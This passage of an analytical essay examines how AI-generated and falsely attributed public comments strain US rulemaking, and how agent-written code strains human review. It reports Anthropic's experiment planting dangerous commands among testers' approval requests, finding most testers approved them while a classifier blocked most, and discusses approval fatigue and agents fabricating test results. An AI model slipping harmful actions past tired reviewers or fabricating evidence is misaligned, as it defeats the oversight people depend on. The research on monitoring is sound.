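The respondents were online survey workers, and experienced agency staff might have done better. Weiss had also thrown out the half of the output that read badly, so the survey tested a model with a human editor. Both are fair objections to the result as a measure of GPT-2, but they matter little now because current models write far better and don't need the editor.

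The content of the comments is more worrying than the survey score. Some made arguments like those that had persuaded courts to block similar programmes in other states, and an agency would have to take such arguments seriously. One was written as if by a social worker with over 35 years' experience in Idaho. An agency can disregard nonsense and comments under obviously false names, such as the ten submitted to the FCC under the name "Elvis Presley", but it can't tell from the text that this social worker doesn't exist.

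### Southern California's gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than half a dozen.

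Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organised the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology republished a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of the campaign under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline goes further than the article, which says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI for these messages, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

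The evidence of false attribution is better, though thin. District staff wrote to 172 people named on the comments, and five replied. Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found several messages from one CiviClick address that were made to look as if different people had sent them. They found another email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted.

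Three out of five replies is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. They may not have been typical, because people who find a stranger's letter under their name have more reason to reply. The district would need about 96 replies to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, which would mean contacting around 3,300 people at the same response rate. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so 20,000 real supporters would be a response rate of about 4%, which isn't absurd.

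No one can show that the comments decided the vote, although insiders told the *Times* that they almost certainly influenced it. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But two changed votes would have reversed the result. The district's board is made up largely of politicians, who may quite properly care how many residents object, so false names do more damage there than in a federal docket, where the number of comments has no legal weight.

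Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people named on comments against air-quality rules told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them hadn't written. In all of these cases, people discovered the problem by contacting the supposed author. An AI detector wouldn't have shown whether that person had agreed to the message, because someone can sincerely endorse a letter written by software.

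### Counting and grouping

Comment volumes were rising well before AI agents. Marcum and Paine found an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on rulemaking dockets in 2000–2007, 279,000 in 2008–2015, and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A few controversial dockets receive most of the comments.

The public totals have also been unreliable. Until September 4, 2026, anyone who attached a file on Regulations.gov could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the docket's count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe trying this on a docket with 310 comments. The next day, the docket's count was over a million. The table shows that test and three other dockets.

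| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bureau of Land Management, test | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The test itself |
| White House budget office, research grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
| Aviation safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflated entries |
| EPA, Waters of the United States | 121,798 | 2,095 | Form letters grouped together |

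News reports said the research grants docket received half a million comments, about three times the real number. The EPA's gap between comments received and comments posted is harmless, because the agency posts one representative copy of each mass letter, and 47 such copies probably account for most of the comments that weren't posted.

Grouping mass-mailed comments saves reviewers a great deal of work. When the EPA proposed limits on PFAS chemicals in drinking water in 2023, it received about 122,200 comments. According to Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), about 120,500 came from mass mailings and 1,700 were unique. One reviewer divides each comment into passages and labels them by topic, and another checks the labels. If each reviewer spends two hours on a comment, the 1,700 unique comments take 6,800 hours. If a campaign had used AI to word every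 letter differently, and staff had handled all 122,200 comments as unique, the same procedure would take about 489,000 hours, or nearly 250 years of full-time work for one person.

A language model can group letters that make the same argument in different words, which text-matching software can't do if the letters share no sentences. Agencies have begun to use language models for this sort of work. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. Cadmus, a consulting firm, estimates that AI could cut processing time by 30–40%, mostly by taking over downloading, converting and sorting. The estimate is not extravagant,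 although Cadmus sells such services.

The UK government has built a tool called Consult that finds the themes in responses to a public consultation and assigns each response to them. Officials first used it on a live consultation in 2025, when the Scottish Government asked about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and received over 2,000 responses. The government reported that Consult's results were nearly the same as those from officials' own analysis.

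That is reassuring if the aim is to learn what most people said, but US agencies are also legally required to consider the substance of significant comments. A tool that sorts 1,999 of 2,000 comments correctly is 99.95% accurate, but a court could still send the rule back if the one comment it lost contained a new fact. Sorting by support and opposition helps even less, because the APA doesn't require agencies to count how many commenters are on each side.

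Lee also quotes a computer scientist's warning that people generally cannot see how current AI systems reach their conclusions, but the APA requires agencies to give reasons. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, expects that an agency may have to explain in court how it chose, prompted and checked its tool. Public Citizen opposes agencies' use of AI at every stage of rulemaking, which seems too strict. If a model finds a comment and an official reads it and writes the answer, the official can supply the reasons. The model's opacity is a problem for comments that no official sees.

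### One new fact among 50,000 comments

Suppose an agency proposes a safety standard for water pumps and receives 50,000 comments, all written by AI and worded differently. One reports, with test results attached, that a required seal cracks below −20°C. No other comment mentions this, and if it is true, pumps that meet the standard would fail in cold states.

The agency can't throw out the 50,000 comments for being AI-written, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't say who or what must draft a comment. Reading each one for ten minutes would take about 8,300 hours, or a little over four years of one person's work. A team of 20 could do it in about ten weeks, which is expensive but possible. Opponents of a rule can therefore delay it by flooding the docket.

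Sampling takes less work, but staff who read 5,000 comments at random have only a 10% chance of seeing the one that raises the seal problem. Grouping by topic may also miss it, because the comment could spend nine paragraphs on costs, like thousands of others, and one on the seal. If the model files it under "costs" and staff read 20 comments from each of 100 groups, they have about a 4% chance of seeing it.

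A better method is to sort claims instead of comments. The agency could have a model list every factual claim and mark those that don't appear in the agency's own studies or in other comments. Suppose it marks 1,000 of 200,000 claims as new. Staff spend five minutes on each, deciding only whether it would affect the rule if true, which takes 83 hours. If 50 would, and each needs two hours of checking, the total is about 183 hours instead of 8,300.

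The agency can still miss the fact. If the model has a 95% chance of marking it as new, and a tired official has a 95% chance of recognising its importance, there is about a 10% chance of losing it. The agency could measure this error rate beforehand by adding 100 invented comments with new facts to a private copy of the docket and counting how many make it through both steps. It could then show the result to a judge.

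Invented facts are the greater threat to this scheme. If 5,000 of the comments each contained a different false claim that would matter if true, checking them all at two hours each would take 10,000 hours, more than reading the whole docket. The agency needs a way to give bare assertions a short answer. Courts don't generally expect it to investigate a claim that comes with no support, so it could ask commenters for a source, data or a contact, and check the supported claims first. At five minutes each, dismissing 5,000 unsupported claims takes 417 hours. This has to be a rule about priority and not about entry, because people often know true things that they can't document. (Agents can also fabricate test results, though faking a laboratory that answers the phone is harder.)

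An opponent might also bury the fact on purpose, to sue when the agency misses it. The law offers some protection against this, because the Supreme Court said in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that people who take part in an agency's proceedings must do so in a way that alerts the agency to their position. A court would probably have little sympathy for a company that hid its best point in its own flood of comments. But if an engineer sent the comment about the seal and strangers sent the other 49,999, the engineer did nothing wrong, and I think a court should hold the agency to its duty.

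### Proposals in Congress and at ACUS

The bill that most closely addresses this problem is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), or H.R. 9643. It would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments. The original text also let agencies post a single copy of a mass comment with the number of people who sent it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) drops that permission and keeps the rest. A committee approved the amended bill 24 to 19 on July 22, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). The House had passed an earlier version in May 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins, its sponsor.

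A check for humans would have stopped Weiss's simple program in 2019. It would do less to stop someone who has a model write 500 comments and submits them by hand, and it wouldn't show whether the people named on a comment had agreed to it, which was the issue in Southern California. The bill states that it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, but it doesn't protect computer-generated comments in the same way and instead requires each agency to adopt a policy on considering them. An agency that disregarded them would risk missing the cracked seal, and a court would then have to decide whether the policy excused the omission.

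Two narrower bills would limit who can comment. Congress Docket's *American Voices in Federal Lands Act* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would require the Bureau of Land Management to consider comments only from US citizens and to deter participation through AI. The other bill, described in Congress Docket's *Safeguarding US Rulemaking Act* (2025), would bar comments from governments and individuals designated as foreign adversaries. Congress can make such exceptions to the APA, but agencies would have to check identities to enforce them, which is hard to do while accepting anonymous comments. The citizens-only rule would also exclude permanent residents, even those who live next to the land in question.

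In October 2026, ACUS returned to the practical side of the problem and asked the public how agencies should collect, share and answer comments. It is accepting replies until December 28 (PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026)). Its 2021 recommendation already covered tests to check that users are human, software for finding duplicates, and help for people whose names are misused. It also encouraged agencies to say which comments would be most useful to them (The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021)). For example, if the pump agency had asked, "Do you have test data on these seals in extreme temperatures?", the engineer could have answered in a separate box, and staff could have read that box first.

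## When the submissions come from an organisation's own agents

A federal agency has to take comments from everybody, but a company that runs its own AI agents can slow them down or switch them off. It knows which team started each agent, so nobody can get round a limit by opening extra accounts. It also pays the reviewers, so it has a reason to count their time before deciding how much the agents should produce. If an agent writes a code change for $1 and a reviewer paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to review it, the change is worth making only if the company expects to gain more than $51 from it.

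The employee who starts an agent gets credit for the finished change, but a colleague usually spends the time reviewing it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590. One interviewee mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week. Another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". A company could fix part of this by charging each team for the hours spent reviewing its agents' work, like an internal submission fee.

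### Review queues inside companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such a queue. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers reached it in ten months, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

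| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Of these, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

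The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the review the company gave up had been catching very little. But these measures miss undiscovered security holes and code that works but nobody understands.

Newman and colleagues found that 56% of respondents have more trouble keeping up with reviews than before AI coding tools, and 22% have less. At least half the time they review, 35% are less thorough than they want to be. About a quarter say that, at least half the time, authors can't explain their own changes. Only 9% of those invited responded, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

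### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents sent to GitHub projects in 2025. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined projects with at least 500 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Maintainers of those projects merged 61% of the closed agent pull requests (6,774 of 11,048).

Researchers disagree about whether people's pull requests are merged more often than agents'. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites lower merge rates for agents. In its own analysis of 40,214 pull requests, the submitter's characteristics mattered most for both groups. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did better than people. At the company that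 He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes merged at the same rate as others, after allowing for author, month and size. A single merge rate for all agents therefore isn't very informative, and it depends on the reviewers' standards as well as the quality of the code.

The results on review time also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests in public projects merge several times faster than people's. Inside the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge. The results probably differ because many public changes never join a queue. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent pull requests, while the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of the human ones.

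Agent pull requests often have no record that a person looked at them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent pull requests had a recorded review, but AI alone produced 58% of these reviews, so about 30% of all agent pull requests had a recorded human contribution. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Duma and colleagues, that 61.4% had no human review on record. Some maintainers will have read the code without commenting, so the share that people looked at is probably higher than these figures suggest.

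Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. They contrast this with *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which found that scrutiny weakens as people get used to agents.

Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The reviewers who became more approving were mostly the ones who commented less. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which suggests growing backlogs.

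Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that experience still predicted approval after allowing for the date and the size of the change. But neither analysis measures whether the code deserved approval. Someone who has used an agent for months may have learned which tasks it does well, in which case we should expect higher approval with fewer comments.

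Both trends can be real, because more agent changes may now get a human review while each review is less thorough.

### Approving an agent's actions

Agents also create review work before they finish anything, by asking permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

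Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't alarming by itself. How people respond to a harmful command is a better test. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier, which checks each command instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

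The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, and if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. So people seem especially likely to miss the commands that the classifier misses.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it sells the agent and interruptions make the agent less useful. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. It would also help to know how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these concerns to explain away, and the decline over a session matches what Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*.

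Asking less often can therefore be safer, a point that *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes about human approval in general. Suppose a user refuses 5% of the dangerous commands they see when the agent asks about everything, but 17% when it asks only about a short list. The user will stop more dangerous commands with the short list as long as it contains at least 30% of them, which even a poor filter could achieve.

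People also pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of the plans. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that somebody has read the plan. Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of oversight on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites another Anthropic finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more.

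### Why checking becomes the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification will limit what the whole economy can get from AI. In their model, a company can safely hand a task to an agent if two conditions hold:

c_A < w and c_H < B.

Here c_A is the cost of having the agent do the task, w is the human wage, c_H is the cost of having a person verify the result, and B is the most that the company will spend on verification. They write the cost of verification as

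c_H = w × t / S,

where t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the verifier's experience. More computing power keeps lowering c_A but does nothing to t or S. A growing number of tasks therefore meet the first condition but not the second. If an agent can do a $100 task for $5, but checking it costs $60 and the company will spend only $40, the company has to give up the saving or use the work unchecked.

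Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use it unchecked, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. That reasoning only partly applies to a company's own code. The company pays for an outage that stops its sales, but its customers suffer most if the code leaks their medical records. Higher liability would raise B, and better tools for tracing what an agent did would lower c_H.

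They also expect S to fall. People become good at checking work by first doing it themselves, and agents are taking over the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn. The survey by Newman and colleagues provides slight evidence of this, as 62% agreed that reviewing now feels less like mentoring and 19% disagreed.

Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large these effects are. Its bleakest conclusion, that the share of work people can verify shrinks towards zero, depends on agents' output growing without limit. A company that pays for both the agents and the reviewers can stop that growth earlier. The company in He and colleagues' study could have done so too, but it let unreviewed changes multiply. Review time didn't limit its output at all, so the result looks more like the decision to leave work unchecked that Catalini and colleagues predict than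 like a bottleneck.

If experts can't check everything, someone has to decide what they check. Achim cites *The Verification Hill* by Rohit Lamba (2026), which derives how long verification takes from *sequential inference*, in which a checker gathers evidence one piece at a time and stops once sure enough either way. The paper applies the result to triage and organisational hierarchy.

A standard textbook model shows why triage helps. Suppose each clue points the right way three times out of four, and a reviewer stops when the odds reach 81 to 1 for or against a change. Starting from even odds, the reviewer needs about 7.8 clues on average. If the change comes from a source that is right nine times out of ten, the reviewer needs about 4.6. Doubtful changes therefore take the most time, and settling the easy cases beforehand leaves reviewers more time for the doubtful ones.

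Junior reviewers can settle the clear cases and pass the rest to senior reviewers. If a junior reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of 100 changes and passes on the 20 that remain unclear, a senior reviewer who needs 30 minutes per change spends 10 hours instead of 50. The company could also save the junior reviewer's 17 hours by giving the first pass to AI, but it would then lose the work that trains its next senior reviewer.

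### Whether AI reviewers remove the limit

One reply to Catalini and colleagues is that AI can check the work too. Anthropic's experiment supports this for narrow questions, such as whether a command would delete something important. On those questions, the classifier was unaffected by fatigue and did far better than the people it replaced.

Code review is a harder case, because a reviewer also has to judge whether a change is a good idea. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Of those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people who used AI had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, presumably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found similarly mixed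 results in open source, where AI participation was associated with shorter delays in some groups of projects and longer delays in another.

An AI review that a person must read adds to that person's work unless it replaces something they would have done. The large savings in work come when the company lets the AI approve changes alone. The company in He and colleagues' study began doing this for some changes near the end of the study, and a few companies have gone much further. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans". The Debian project's guidelines, by contrast, require a human to review every change.

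Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so the company would count more work as verified while actual reliability fell. Models tend to rate their own output highly, which makes this more likely. The objection is weaker when the checker is a different model, or when it runs tests instead of giving an opinion. AI review should also be compared with real human reviewers, not perfect ones, and a real reviewer with 30 more changes to get through often approves without comment. AI reviewers can probably take over most routine checks, but somebody must still check how well they do them, which takes less human time than doing all the reviews.

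### A review budget of 40 hours

Suppose a company has 40 reviewer hours a week, or about five people each reviewing for the 6–10 hours that Newman and colleagues found typical. Its agents produce 400 changes a week, which would take 100 hours to review. The company automatically sorts the changes into three risk classes by the files they modify. Reviewers read every high-risk change and a random sample of the others.

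| Risk class | Changes | Minutes per review | Hours to review all | Changes reviewed | Hours used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High (such as payments and logins) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Medium | 100 | 20 | 33 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 250 | 10 | 42 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 400 | | 100 | 110 | 40 |

Now suppose that an agent makes the same mistake, such as failing to handle an empty file, in 2% of the medium-risk and low-risk changes. That is 7 changes out of 350. If reviewers sample n changes and notice the fault in a share s of the faulty ones they read, the chance of catching it at least once is roughly

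1 − (1 − 0.02s)ⁿ.

| Changes sampled | Hours | If reviewers always notice | If they notice half the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 7.5 | 45% | 26% |
| 60 | 15 | 70% | 45% |
| 120 | 30 | 91% | 70% |

With 60 changes sampled, attentive reviewers have a 70% chance of catching the fault in the first week and a 97% chance within three weeks. Once they know about it, they can search for other cases and correct the agent's instructions. If they rushed and read 120 changes in the same 15 hours, they would have to notice the fault in at least half the changes that contain it to match the 70% chance. The company can measure s by planting known faults in the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

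Sampling is far less effective against unrelated mistakes. If the 7 faulty changes each contain a different error, the sample will include only 1.2 of them on average, and the other 5.8 will ship. Sampling is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.2% of changes, a sample of 60 has only an 11% chance of including one.

A cap would change this. Suppose the 400 changes come from 20 agents that produce 20 each, and the company limits each agent to 8. If the mix of risks stays the same, reviewing all 160 remaining changes takes exactly 40 hours. The company loses 60% of the agents' output but may lose less of its value. If each agent ranks its own work correctly, its best 8 changes contain about 63% of the total value, under the same assumptions that Lawford used for papers.

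Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how much a fault costs. If the average change is worth $200, the cap costs about $30,000 a week and stops 5.8 unrelated faults from shipping, or roughly $5,000 per fault. That would be too much to pay for an internal dashboard, where somebody will notice a mistake and fix it the next day, but worth paying for software that calculates drug doses.

The company would have to apply the cap to teams rather than individual agents, since a team could otherwise get around it by starting more agents. The cap should also count reviewer minutes instead of pull requests, because agents can easily put two changes in one pull request. Even without a cap, the median pull request in He and colleagues' study grew from 35 lines to 61.

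The company could also keep all 400 changes and have the agents rank them by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose the 60 changes ranked most likely to be wrong contain half of the 7 faulty ones. Reviewers who read those 60 will see 3.5 faulty changes instead of 1.2. But an agent that can't detect a mistake will rank it as safe every time, and reviewers who follow the ranking will never see it. If they read the 30 changes ranked most likely to be wrong and 30 chosen at random from the rest, they have about a 45% chance each week of catching a fault that the agents always miss.
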